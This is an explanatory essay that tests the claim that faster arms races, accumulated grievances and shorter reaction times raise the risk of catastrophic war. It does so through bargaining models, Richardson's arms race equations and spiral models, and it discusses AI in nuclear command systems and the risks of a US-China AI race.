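# Arms Races, Grievances and Shrinking Reaction Times as Causes of Catastrophic War

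## The claim, and why war needs explaining

Some international relations scholars argue that the danger of catastrophic war grows as arms races speed up, grievances accumulate and leaders have less time to react. Parts of this argument are about a century old. An arms race is a rapid, simultaneous military build-up by rivals, each reacting to the other. A grievance is an unresolved complaint or claim that one state or group holds against another, for example over a border or the treatment of a minority. Reaction time is the time between a warning or provocation and the moment when someone must choose a response.

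Catastrophic conflict means a war between major powers, above all a nuclear one, that could kill many millions. Researchers disagree on the threshold for catastrophe. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) set the minimum for a global catastrophe at one million deaths, across several regions and within several years at most, but they admit that any threshold is open to dispute.

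Laid out link by link, the argument is a chain:

1. Grievances produce disputes, in which one state makes demands of another or threatens it.
2. Some disputes become crises, meaning confrontations in which leaders see a raised chance of war and limited time to respond.
3. Arming raises the stakes of a crisis, because each side has more to fear from the other's forces.
4. Short reaction time leaves errors uncorrected, so a misread signal or a false alarm can set off an attack before anyone has checked it.

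Any of these links can hold while the next one fails. Many border disputes last for decades without a crisis, and a crisis between heavily armed states can end in a negotiated retreat, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. Evidence for one link is therefore not, by itself, evidence for the whole chain.

In a recent version of the claim, smaller wars could lead to war between great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how great powers get drawn into a regional war on opposing sides and come under pressure to escalate to a higher level of violence or threat, after which efforts to calm the situation may succeed or fail. Less directly, many small wars together sour relations between the great powers and make every later confrontation harder to manage. The paper concludes that more small wars probably do mean a higher chance of great-power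 war as AI advances. But it explicitly judges only the direction of the change and not its size, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know how much to worry.

Discussions of the claim also tend to treat three questions as one: whether wars become more frequent, whether they become worse, and whether they start by mistake. The answers can differ. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a widely used record of armed conflict, the war between Russia and Ukraine caused about 62 per cent of all battle-related deaths worldwide in 2025. A year with twice as many small wars but none on that scale would have more wars and fewer battle-related deaths. Arming might even make wars rarer but worse, a trade-off that defenders of nuclear weapons broadly accept.

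The question about mistakes is harder to define because "mistake" can mean at least two things. A leader may misjudge how strong or determined an opponent is, or may respond to an attack that is not happening. As Fearon noted in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), most historians and political scientists think leaders wanted most wars, in the sense that they saw them as costly gambles worth taking. The First World War is the usual example of a war nobody wanted, but historians dispute even that case.

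### The bargaining range

War is puzzling whether or not leaders wanted it. Fighting destroys lives and property, so both sides would have done better to agree in advance on whatever the war eventually settled. James Fearon, an American political scientist, made their failure to do so the central question for any account of war between rational governments.

Fearon illustrates the point with two players who have to divide $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking the whole sum, and each pays $20, win or lose. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each player between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting.

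In the general version, states A and B dispute something with a value of 1. A gets a share x, and B gets the rest. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A c<sub>A</sub> and B c<sub>B</sub>. If neither state likes or dislikes risk, A prefers any x above p − c<sub>A</sub> to war, and B prefers any x below p + c<sub>B</sub> to war. The shares between those two points form the bargaining range, which has a width of c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>. The range is therefore never empty as long as war costs both sides something.

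The result rests on three assumptions, which Fearon considers mild. The first is that both states recognise there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. The second is that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception. The third is that the thing in dispute can be divided.

Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making its expected cost too high, fits this picture. If the cost of war in the example rises from $20 to $60, fighting is worth −$10 to each player, so both would prefer any possible split. Nuclear weapons raise the cost much further, provided that the victim of a nuclear attack can still retaliate with its own nuclear weapons, an ability called second-strike capability. By this reasoning, a nuclear war between rational, well-informed governments is about the hardest kind of war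 to explain, and anyone who thinks it likely has to show why bargaining would fail.

### Why bargains fail

One of Fearon's three explanations is private information. Leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that the other side does not, and they have reasons to mislead, since a state that looks stronger gets a better deal. If both players in the $100 example felt certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy them both.

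Something close to this happened in 1904. Russian leaders believed that they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Together, the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had much better intelligence than Russia but could not use it in negotiations, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

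Another explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it, typically once it has grown stronger. This problem helps explain both preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects the balance of power to shift against it, and pre-emptive war, in which it attacks because it believes the other side is about to strike. Fearon compares pre-emption to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

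An advantage in striking first narrows the range of peaceful deals that can hold when the same $100 is at stake. If the side that attacks first wins 60 per cent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $40, and each player must get at least that much from a deal to leave the other alone. The range shrinks from $30–$70 to $40–$60. If the first attacker wins 75 per cent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $55 to each player, and $100 is not enough to give both that much. Both would still prefer some deals to war, since they cannot both strike first, but neither can trust the other to honour one.

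Fearon doubts that this extreme case has ever occurred. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he does not find them reasoning that way. They had also lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other causes of war worse by narrowing the range. This role is smaller than the one popular accounts of 1914 give them, but it is enough for the chain to work.

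The third explanation is that some stakes cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, which only one could hold. Fearon finds this the weakest of the three explanations because states can pay each other, trade one issue against another, or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that it is not a separate explanation. Even if the prize were indivisible, a lottery with the same odds as the war would spare both sides the destruction, but the loser could refuse to hand over the prize, which makes this a commitment problem.

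Powell also thinks that scholars have relied too much on private information. If ignorance caused wars, then learning about an opponent should make war less likely. But in 1939 the British government went to war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to grant it. Powell adds that the simple model leaves out the cost of keeping peace between armed rivals. A state may prefer to fight if it expects that paying for deterrence year after year will cost more than trying to remove the threat. An arms race could therefore cause a war without any misunderstanding.

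The security dilemma is the situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Many writers use it to explain war, but Fearon objects that it explains arming much better than fighting, since two frightened states can still prefer a settlement. If the state that armed first foresaw that this would provoke an attack, we still need to explain why it did not bargain instead. If it did not foresee the attack, the war came from a miscalculation, and we need to explain why nobody managed to send a clearer signal.

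The same test applies to each pressure in the chain. Grievances give states something to bargain over, but they do not by themselves explain why bargaining fails. Arming matters if it shifts power quickly, conceals strength or rewards whoever attacks first. Short reaction time matters because signals, checks and offers all take time, and in a false alarm there may be no bargaining at all. Fearon sets aside two other explanations for war, that leaders are often irrational and that they seldom suffer its losses themselves. He considers the second very important in practice. Either could cause a war even when a good bargain is available.

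### From 1914 to the AI race

Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when war broke out in 1914, later gave the claim its best-known early form. He concluded that militarism and the armaments that went with it had made the war inevitable. In his account, governments had armed to feel secure and had ended up afraid. One country enlarged its army and built railways towards the frontier, its neighbour did the same, and each insisted that it was only taking precautions (the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson later put this kind of spiral into equations). Grey thought Germany finally struck while it still believed itself unbeatable because it feared being afraid later. In modern terms, that is a preventive war. Grey was not a neutral witness, and he also blamed German ill-will towards Britain at some length, so even in his account it is difficult to separate arming from grievance.

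Nuclear weapons drew more attention to reaction time during the Cold War. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side considers striking because it suspects the other of considering it too. Powell replied in 1989 that no such dynamic exists between rational adversaries. Interest in giving machines a part in these decisions also dates from the Cold War. Maas and colleagues mention discussions of using AI to help manage nuclear command and control, and a ten-year, $1 billion American programme, begun in the 1980s, that aimed at full machine intelligence.

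The current argument about AI draws on both traditions, and its mechanisms are recognisably Fearon's. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China would speed up the automation of warfare, leaving less time for decisions in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a war believing they had a good chance of winning. Each might also fear that the other was about to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and gain a lasting advantage.

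Daryl Kimball makes the narrower case about nuclear weapons in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026). American, Chinese and Russian forces are bringing AI into conventional and nuclear command systems to process more information faster, and Kimball expects this to leave less time for meaningful human judgment. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises a similar worry about years rather than minutes, arguing that if AI speeds up technological change in general, societies will have to settle large questions faster than their institutions were designed to.

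Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case they will not start wars over it. It is also hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over its data centres, although they think a government might take the risk if it saw a decisive advantage slipping away. They also report Fearon's own view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from attacks devised by a superintelligence. Sarah Kreps, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that faster AI development could make relations between the powers more stable. Kempkey and colleagues think much depends on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders, which nobody yet knows.

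### Spending, warheads and wars

The conditions described in the claim are common today. World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, according to *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). That was 2.9 per cent more than in 2024 after inflation, the eleventh yearly rise in a row, and 41 per cent more than a decade earlier. American spending fell by 7.5 per cent to $954 billion, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine, but spending in the rest of the world grew by 9.2 per cent. Europe's rose by 14 per cent.

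This is less clearly an arms race than the totals suggest. China's spending rose by 7.4 per cent to an estimated $336 billion, its 31st consecutive annual rise. But it was 1.7 per cent of China's economic output in 2025, the same as its average share since 2016, so the military budget has grown in line with the economy. Russia, which is at war, spent 7.5 per cent of its output, while the world as a whole spent 2.5 per cent.

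Nuclear arsenals are changing in a way that the overall total does not show. The estimates below come from SIPRI (2025) and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

| Nuclear warheads, all nine nuclear-armed states | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total, including retired warheads | 12,241 | 12,187 |
| In military stockpiles, available for use | 9,614 | 9,745 |
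| Deployed with missiles and aircraft | 3,912 | 4,012 |

The total fell only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling old warheads, and the number available for use went up. The warheads that matter most for reaction time are the 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China, with about 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. Russia and the United States still hold about 83 per cent of the usable stockpile, and New START, which limited their long-range forces, expired in February 2026.

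Uppsala University counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight of them were between states, up from two in 2023. Rustad (2026) notes in *Conflict trends* that several dormant border disputes had turned violent, as we would expect from the first link of the chain. Thirteen conflicts passed 1,000 battle deaths in the year, the threshold for a war in the Uppsala data.

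Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. Roughly 91,000 of them died in attacks on civilians, especially in Sudan, or in fighting between groups such as drug cartels, and those deaths have little direct bearing on war between major powers. The year's eight conflicts between states included brief fighting in May between India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed. SIPRI reports that India struck air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and that both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. The war between Russia and Ukraine was by far the deadliest of the eight. It killed at least 94,700 people during the year, a little under a tenth of the million deaths that Maas and colleagues took as their threshold for a global catastrophe.

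## How rival states drive each other's arming

Lewis Fry Richardson was a British physicist and a Quaker, known in his lifetime mainly for his work on the weather. While serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War he began to write down the causes of war as equations, and most research on arms races still starts from his model. It has two countries, with arms levels x and y, and one equation for how quickly each level changes:

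dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term ky is the first country's reaction to its rival's arms. The larger k is, the faster the country builds for each unit its rival holds. The term −ax is the burden of cost, which slows the country's buildup more as its own stock of arms grows. The last term, g, is a grievance, which pushes the country to arm regardless of what its rival holds. The second equation has the same three parts.

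In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) described the terms g and h in his equations as feelings about the treaty situation, not about arms, and said they could be positive or negative. A contented country has a negative g and would disarm if nothing else pushed it. Richardson thought large groups behave regularly enough for such equations to be instructive, but he called his treatment a caricature. He thought statistics could not help much because there had been only three great arms races, and the third was still going on.

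Arming settles when both rates of change are zero, so that ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. The second of these gives y = (lx + h)/b. Putting that into the first gives the resting level:

x* = (kh + bg)/(ab − kl)

The two countries will move towards this point only if ab is greater than kl. If the first country adds one unit of arms, the second eventually adds l/b units in response, and the first then adds k/a units for each of those, or kl/ab in total. Each round is therefore kl/ab times the size of the one before, so the build-up dies out if this ratio is less than 1 and keeps growing if it is greater than 1. Grievances raise the level at which two rivals settle, but in this model they cannot turn a race that would settle into one that would not, because they do not appear in the condition.

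When the two countries are identical, the resting level simplifies to g/(a − k). With a set at 1, it comes out as follows:

| | Reaction k = 0.5 | Reaction k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance g = 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Grievance g = 20 | 40 | 200 |

Strong reactions to a rival's arms multiply the effect of a grievance. Doubling the grievance adds 20 units of arms on each side when the rivals react mildly, and 100 when they react strongly. An estimate of the effect of grievances based on rivals that react mildly would therefore be far too low for those that react strongly.

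If k is greater than a, the arsenals of two aggrieved countries never settle at a stable level. Contented countries can also end up in an arms race if their arsenals are large enough to begin with. With k = 1.5, a = 1 and g = −10, two equal arsenals below 20 shrink to nothing, while two equal arsenals above 20 grow without limit. A past war or scare could therefore start a race between countries that no longer have any quarrel.

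Adding a third country makes it harder for an arms race to settle. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that each pair among three countries may be stable while the three together are not. For instance, if the reaction to a rival (k) is 0.6 and the burden of cost (a) is 1, two rivals that each have a grievance of 10 settle at an arms level of 25. If three states each react that strongly to both of the others, each state's combined reaction is 1.2, which exceeds the burden of cost, and arming grows without limit.

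### Speeding everything up

If every term in the equations doubles, the resting level becomes 2g/(2a − 2k), which is still g/(a − k). In the first example, the two countries therefore still end up at 20, but in half the time. The gap between two equal arsenals and their resting level halves every 0.7 years instead of every 1.4.

In this model, faster competition is therefore more dangerous only if the acceleration is uneven. If states learn to respond to each other's weapons more quickly while taxpayers and parliaments object no faster, k rises and a does not, and the resting level climbs from 20 towards 100 or beyond. Forethought's worry that technology will outrun institutions is about this kind of unevenness.

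A fixed delay is another source of unevenness. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) adds a lag to the equations to allow for intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory building. The race then settles only if ab is greater than kl and the lag is below a threshold, which for identical countries is π/(2(a + k)). With a = 1 and k = 0.5, that is about 1.05 years. If every reaction doubles in speed, the threshold falls to about 0.52 years. With a lag of nine months, the race would have settled before the change, but now any small difference between the two sides grows into ever wider swings, with each overtaking the other in turn. An earlier researcher, Hill, had put the threshold three times too high.

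The lag in this result applies to a country's awareness of its own costs as well as to its view of the rival. If governments felt their own costs at once and only learned about the rival late, the arms race would settle however late they learned, as long as ab exceeded kl. The danger therefore comes mainly from budgets that respond slowly to a country's own costs. Faria and Martynyuk also conclude that beyond some delay peace is impossible even if both sides want it. That is too strong, because the equations describe quantities of arms and do not model the outbreak of war.

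Richardson's equations don't explain how an arms race leads to war. He suggested that exponential growth in arms could lead to war, but Smith points out that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead. The states in the model don't decide to attack, choose how much to build, consider what the rival wants or learn from what it does. Richardson knew this, and said the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think.

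### Fear between states that want peace

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of how states might reason when they decide to arm. Because few weapons are purely defensive, the security dilemma can turn into a spiral in which neighbours arm in reply and the first state to arm ends up less safe than before. Jervis compared this spiral to a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but each would rather defect if it expects the other to. In an arms race, each state would most like nobody to arm and would least like to be the only one without weapons.

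It is not obvious why two governments would arm if both understood that they were in this game. According to *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), Jervis's answer was that leaders are partly irrational and fail to see how their own precautions look to the other side.

Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) showed that arming and fear can feed each other even when both states are rational. In his model, each state may be greedy or may only want security. Neither knows which kind the other is, or how much the other fears it. Greedy states have more reason to arm, so a build-up is evidence of greed and should make a rational neighbour more afraid. Two security seekers can go to war in the model only if striking first brings an advantage, which fits Fearon's view that such an advantage makes other causes of war worse.

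For the same reason, a state that declines to build arms shows that it is probably not greedy. Kydd finds that weak states, and states that racing and war would burden heavily, are especially likely to send this signal. A concession has to carry some military risk to be convincing, since an aggressor would also make one that carried no risk. Verbal assurances are even less convincing. In 1907 the Kaiser told a journalist from the *Daily Telegraph* that Germany was building its navy to use against Japan, which worsened relations with Britain.

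Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, asks when arming is a state's best choice. If a state faces a real threat and cannot protect itself in any other way, building up is rational even if the rival responds. A war that follows may then be caused by the threat rather than the race. Arming itself does harm when a state misjudges its situation and provokes a rival it could have left alone. A historian who sees only that both states' military budgets rose cannot tell which of these happened.

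Fear can also spread through a whole population of possible leaders, nearly all of whom would prefer peace. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) models this as a simple game in which two leaders decide at the same time whether to arm. Each leader knows only their own cost of arming, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. A leader gains 10 by arming against an unarmed rival and loses d by staying unarmed against an armed one.

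Suppose that leaders' costs of arming are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that a leader who is unarmed against an armed rival loses 110, and that one who is armed against an unarmed rival gains 10. The tenth of leaders with costs below 10 will arm whatever they expect the rival to do. A leader whose cost is 15 would stay unarmed if sure that the rival would too. But there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival is one of those who always arm, so staying unarmed has an expected loss of 11, while arming has an expected loss of 6 (the cost of 15 minus a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10). The same is true of everyone with a cost below 20, so they all arm. This raises the chance of facing an armed rival to 20 per cent, which leads everyone with a cost below 30 to arm, and so on up to 100. Every leader ends up arming, although nine in ten would have stayed unarmed if sure that the rival would too.

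If d is 60 instead, the process stops early. The cut-off rises from 10 to 15, then to 17.5, and never passes 20, so only a fifth of leaders arm. The general formula for the cut-off has the same form as Richardson's resting level, an initial push plus the further increases it sets off. When d is 60, each increase is half the size of the one before, and when d is 110, the increases do not shrink at all.

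How far fear spreads depends on the leaders who fall between the peaceful and the aggressive. As Baliga and Sjöström note, Kydd's model has only a few distinct kinds of state, so if greedy ones are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm. Fear spreads from leader to leader only if their aggressiveness varies continuously, so that there is always someone whom the next small scare would lead to arm. The game is also played only once. Rivals who face each other for decades must consider that their own build-up may start the race they fear, which gives peaceful leaders a reason to hold back.

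Talks can reduce the risk of an arms race even when leaders are free to lie. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, talking can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, provided that very few leaders would arm regardless of what their rival does. Leaders in the middle of the range, who care most about matching the rival, declare themselves hawks. Two self-declared doves can therefore rule out that middle group and risk not arming. The equilibrium is odd because two self-declared hawks also refrain from arming, and it would be difficult to find a negotiation that followed it closely.

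Arms talks have a mixed record. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany take a "naval holiday" the following year, and Germany refused. In 1935 Germany agreed to keep its fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to honour the deal. Baliga and Sjöström think the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they agreed to the 1963 test ban treaty. They add that talk is useless if a state would do better by attacking first even when its opponent is peaceful.

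In the spiral models, both sides arm because they misjudge or cannot verify each other's intentions. Kydd has also modelled the hawks' view, in *Arms Races and Arms Control*, where two states have a real conflict of interest and at least one may be unable to sustain higher spending. Each has a reason to keep building in case the other gives up. Arms control is then hardest to achieve when it is most needed, and restraint that would reassure a frightened rival could encourage a rival of this kind to hold out for more.

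### When more weapons make war less likely

The economists Intriligator and Brito (1984) argued in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* that, between nuclear powers, a high level of arms can be safer than a low one. They modelled a missile war between two states and found that a race to arm or to disarm could lead to either peace or war, depending on the arsenals at the start and end of the race.

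In a simplified version, suppose that a missile aimed at the enemy's missiles destroys half of one on average, and that a state needs 100 surviving missiles to threaten unacceptable retaliation. If both sides have 100 missiles, whichever fires first leaves the other with 50, too few to deter. If both have 400, the victim still has 200, enough to deter an attack. If the four resting levels in the table above are read as numbers of missiles, the highest, 200, is unexpectedly the only one at which both sides keep enough to retaliate.

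By this logic, cutting from 400 missiles a side to 100 would make both states unsafe. But a cut to 250 would do no harm, because 125 missiles on each side would survive a first strike, so the model is an argument against deep disarmament but not against arms control in general. During a build-up, if one side reaches 250 missiles while the other still has 150, a first strike would leave the slower side with only 25. Two states could therefore pass through a dangerous period on the way to a safe one, most likely if the build-up is rapid and lopsided.

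Better weapons can undo the safety that larger numbers bring. If improved accuracy raises the average number of missiles that each attacking missile destroys from 0.5 to 0.8, a state with 400 missiles keeps only 80 after an equal rival fires all of its own, too few to deter that rival. If each attacking missile destroys one or more, for example because it carries several warheads, equal arsenals of any size fail to deter. Intriligator and Brito therefore found that a race to improve the quality of weapons can make crises less stable.

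*Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) sets out the more detailed model behind this work. It includes the time missiles take to arrive, during which the victim may detect the launch and fire back, and the attacker's uncertainty about which silos are already empty. An attacker who targets both missiles and cities fires at missiles first and later switches to cities. Arms levels settle if each government responds only to what its rival has now, but they may not if governments forecast what the rival will have later and build against that, as real defence ministries do.

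The argument also assumes that leaders start wars only after this kind of calculation, but a larger arsenal does not protect against a launch by mistake.

### How well the models fit real spending

Richardson tested his equations on the military budgets of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took their exponential growth as support. But other causes can produce the same curve. Budgets may grow because arms manufacturers and generals lobby for them, or because both countries fear a third. China's military budget, for example, has grown in line with its economy, and a state that gave its forces a fixed share of output would produce much the same record without reacting to anyone.

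Researchers have had limited success fitting the equations to pairs of rivals. The equations fit India and Pakistan best. According to Smith, the two countries' military spending followed a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith report in *Determining Military Expenditures* (2009) that even for the American–Soviet race the results are ambiguous and depend on how researchers set up the test, and that repeated attempts have found no clear race between Greece and Turkey.

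Part of the problem is that the model doesn't specify whether to count money or warheads, which exchange rate to use or how many years a reaction takes, so researchers have to decide. As Smith observes, a determined researcher can keep changing these choices until they get the answer they expected, and a test may fail because of a bad choice rather than a bad theory.

Studies of many countries at once find a stronger effect. Collier and Hoeffler (2002), in *Military Expenditure*, used five-year averages for 161 countries between 1960 and 1999. When a country's neighbours spent an extra 1 per cent of their combined output on their forces, the country spent an extra 0.6 per cent or so of its own output. If neighbours all face the same new pressure to arm, these reactions multiply its effect by 1/(1 − 0.603), or about 2.5. In Richardson's terms, k is roughly six-tenths of a, well below the ratio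 needed for a runaway race.

They also found an effect resembling Richardson's grievance term. Countries that had fought an international war at any time since 1945 spent about 1.3 per cent of output more on their militaries than other countries did, with no significant sign of the effect fading. If two neighbours have fought each other, the multiplier raises this extra spending to about 3.2 per cent of output for each.

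It is not clear that fear explains why governments respond to their neighbours' military spending. Collier and Hoeffler allow that governments with no good measure of what they need may copy the country next door. Dunne and colleagues separated the two explanations better, using data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. Spending by all the states that affect a country's security, mostly its neighbours, had a strong effect on that country's own military budget. Spending by the hostile states in that group had a small effect that could not be distinguished from zero. This finding fits poorly with Richardson's model, which is about enemies, but most of these years fell after the Cold War, when many governments had less reason to worry about invasion.

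Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, conclude that these reactions probably vary in strength over time, as theory predicts. If so, an estimate of k from one decade is unreliable for the next, and rivals whose arming was settling toward a stable level in the 1990s may not be doing so now. They also warn that researchers have concentrated on races in quantity between similar opponents because those are the easiest to measure. Races in quality may matter more, and total spending is a poor measure of them because a state can make its missiles accurate enough to threaten a rival's silos without much change in its budget.

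## How fast shifts in power create reasons to attack

Rivals in an arms race rarely advance at the same speed. When one pulls ahead, the other has a motive for preventive war. Fearon thinks this motive has mattered more in practice than fear of an imminent attack. He cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

A rising state could promise a declining one generous terms later in return for peace now, but nothing would hold it to that promise. This commitment problem can give the declining state a reason to attack. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would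 have gained great leverage over a country that relied on oil.

### A bargain over two rounds

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in this round of diplomacy and another worth 1 in the next. If they fight now, the winner keeps both prizes. Each side loses 0.1 in a war, whenever it happens. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, and a war in the next round with probability p − Δ.

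If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 2p − 0.1. If it waits, the most it can get in this round is the whole prize. In the next round the rising state will offer just enough to prevent a war, which is p − Δ − 0.1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + p − Δ − 0.1. The cost of war appears in both totals and cancels out, so the declining state prefers war when

p + Δ > 1

With p = 0.6, a shift of 0.3 leaves room for a deal and a shift of 0.5 does not:

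| Value to the declining state | Shift of 0.3 | Shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking now | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Waiting: most it can get this round | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: what it will get next round | 0.2 | 0 |
| Waiting: total | 1.2 | 1.0 |

When the shift is 0.3, the rising state can keep the peace by giving up nine-tenths of the first prize. It still ends up with 0.9 over the two rounds, against 0.7 from a war. When the shift is 0.5, even the whole first prize is not enough to prevent war. Both sides would gain from a deal that gave the declining state all of the first prize and 0.15 of the second. But by the second round, the declining state would have only a one-in-ten chance of winning a war, and its expected losses from fighting would equal its expected gains, so the rising state would have no reason to hand over the 0.15.

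A fast shift in power can lead to war even when neither government has made a mistake. Both agree on who would win now and who would win later, so better intelligence would not prevent the war. Fearon points out that the rising state may even want to give up some of its future strength, if it has a reliable way to do so.

The result depends on how the two sides share what they save by not fighting. If the declining state were sure to get all of that saving in the next round, it would attack only when p + Δ exceeded 1.2, and the shift of 0.5 would no longer cause a war. Powell analyses a version of this kind with an unlimited number of rounds, in which war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. If both states value the future almost as much as the present, the declining one is sure to fight when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. A shift of more than 0.25 meets this condition if war destroys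 a fifth of the stakes, but no shift meets it if war destroys half or more.

A high enough cost of war also stops cancelling out in the two-round case, because a state can always decline to fight and so cannot end up with less than nothing in the next round. If war costs more than 0.2, attacking now is worth less than 1, and the declining state does better to take the first prize and give up the second, however large the shift. Nuclear deterrence works this way in the model. But a government that expected its rival to destroy or subjugate it would value that future below zero, and would accept a higher cost to avoid it.

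### Why speed matters

Adding a third round shows the effect of speed. With p = 0.6, attacking now is worth 1.7 to the declining state. If p falls by 0.3 before the second round, the state can get at most 1.5 by waiting (the first prize plus 0.5 for the other two rounds), so it attacks. If p falls by the same 0.3 in two steps of 0.15, waiting is worth up to 1.8, and a deal is possible.

With n rounds, the declining state attacks when p + (n − 1)Δ is greater than 1, where p is its current chance of winning a war and Δ is how much that chance falls before the next round. A sudden loss affects every later round, but the rising state can compensate its rival only with what is at stake in the current one. If ten rounds are at stake and p is 0.6, a sudden loss of 0.05 is enough to cause a war. The danger depends on how far power shifts in the time it takes to make a worthwhile concession. Meeting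 more often would not help by itself, because diplomats who met twice as often would have half as much to hand over each time.

Powell shows that first-strike advantages work through the same mechanism. A state that makes an offer instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. In the earlier $100 game, if the side that strikes first wins 75 per cent of the time, a player who makes an offer instead may have its chance of winning fall from 75 to 25 per cent, a shift of 0.5, in the time it takes to send a message.

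Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, as Czechoslovakia was in 1938 and the Golan Heights were in 1967. Each concession then weakens the state that makes it and invites another demand. Fearon showed in a later model, which Powell discusses, that this alone does not cause war. If small concessions shift power only slightly, the stronger side takes one after another and the weaker side never finds one worth fighting over. Bargaining can break down when a single concession shifts power sharply, for example because the territory contains a mountain pass.

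### When nobody knows who is ahead

In practice, governments have to guess the size of the shift. Suppose the declining state in the two-round example knows only that it will lose either 0.3 or 0.5. It will attack if it thinks the larger loss is more likely, even if the actual loss would be the smaller one. The rising state can say its gains will be modest, but it would say the same if they were going to be large.

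Fearon finds the same problem in the crisis of July 1914. On 18 July, the German secretary of state wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, Grey may not have seen the need to warn Germany more strongly until 29 July, when backing down had become harder.

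A signal of determination is more convincing when a less determined government might not risk sending it. Building weapons, mobilising troops or stationing forces abroad can send such a signal, but these acts also frighten rivals, and Fearon notes that they can make war more likely. Some states may fight to correct a false impression of their strength. A rising state may want to prove that it is stronger than others realise, and a state that seems to be declining may want to prove that it is not as weak as it looks.

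Rapid technological change probably makes all of this worse. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that states will have more secrets, and more valuable ones, if the technologies behind military power change faster. A state may also be unable to demonstrate a new weapon on a small scale without helping rivals copy or counter it. Rendall and colleagues add that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already hacked its systems.

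Uncertainty can also make war less likely. A government that cannot tell whether it is falling behind may wait for better evidence, and its rival's lead may turn out to be smaller than the government feared. In the model, whether uncertainty raises or lowers the risk of war depends on which error a government is more inclined to make.

### The fear of being struck first

Two states can also frighten each other into war when neither is in decline. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small fear of surprise attack could grow between two rational players who understood their predicament.

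The $100 game suggests that a small fear of attack can grow into war only if striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose that the two players split the money equally in peace and that war costs each of them $20. If the first to strike has a 60 per cent chance of winning the money, a surprise attacker can expect $40, the victim $20, and two players who attack at once $30 each. A player should then attack only if the chance that the other is about to attack is above 50 per cent. If each player sees only a 10 per cent chance, neither has a reason to attack, so the fear does not grow.

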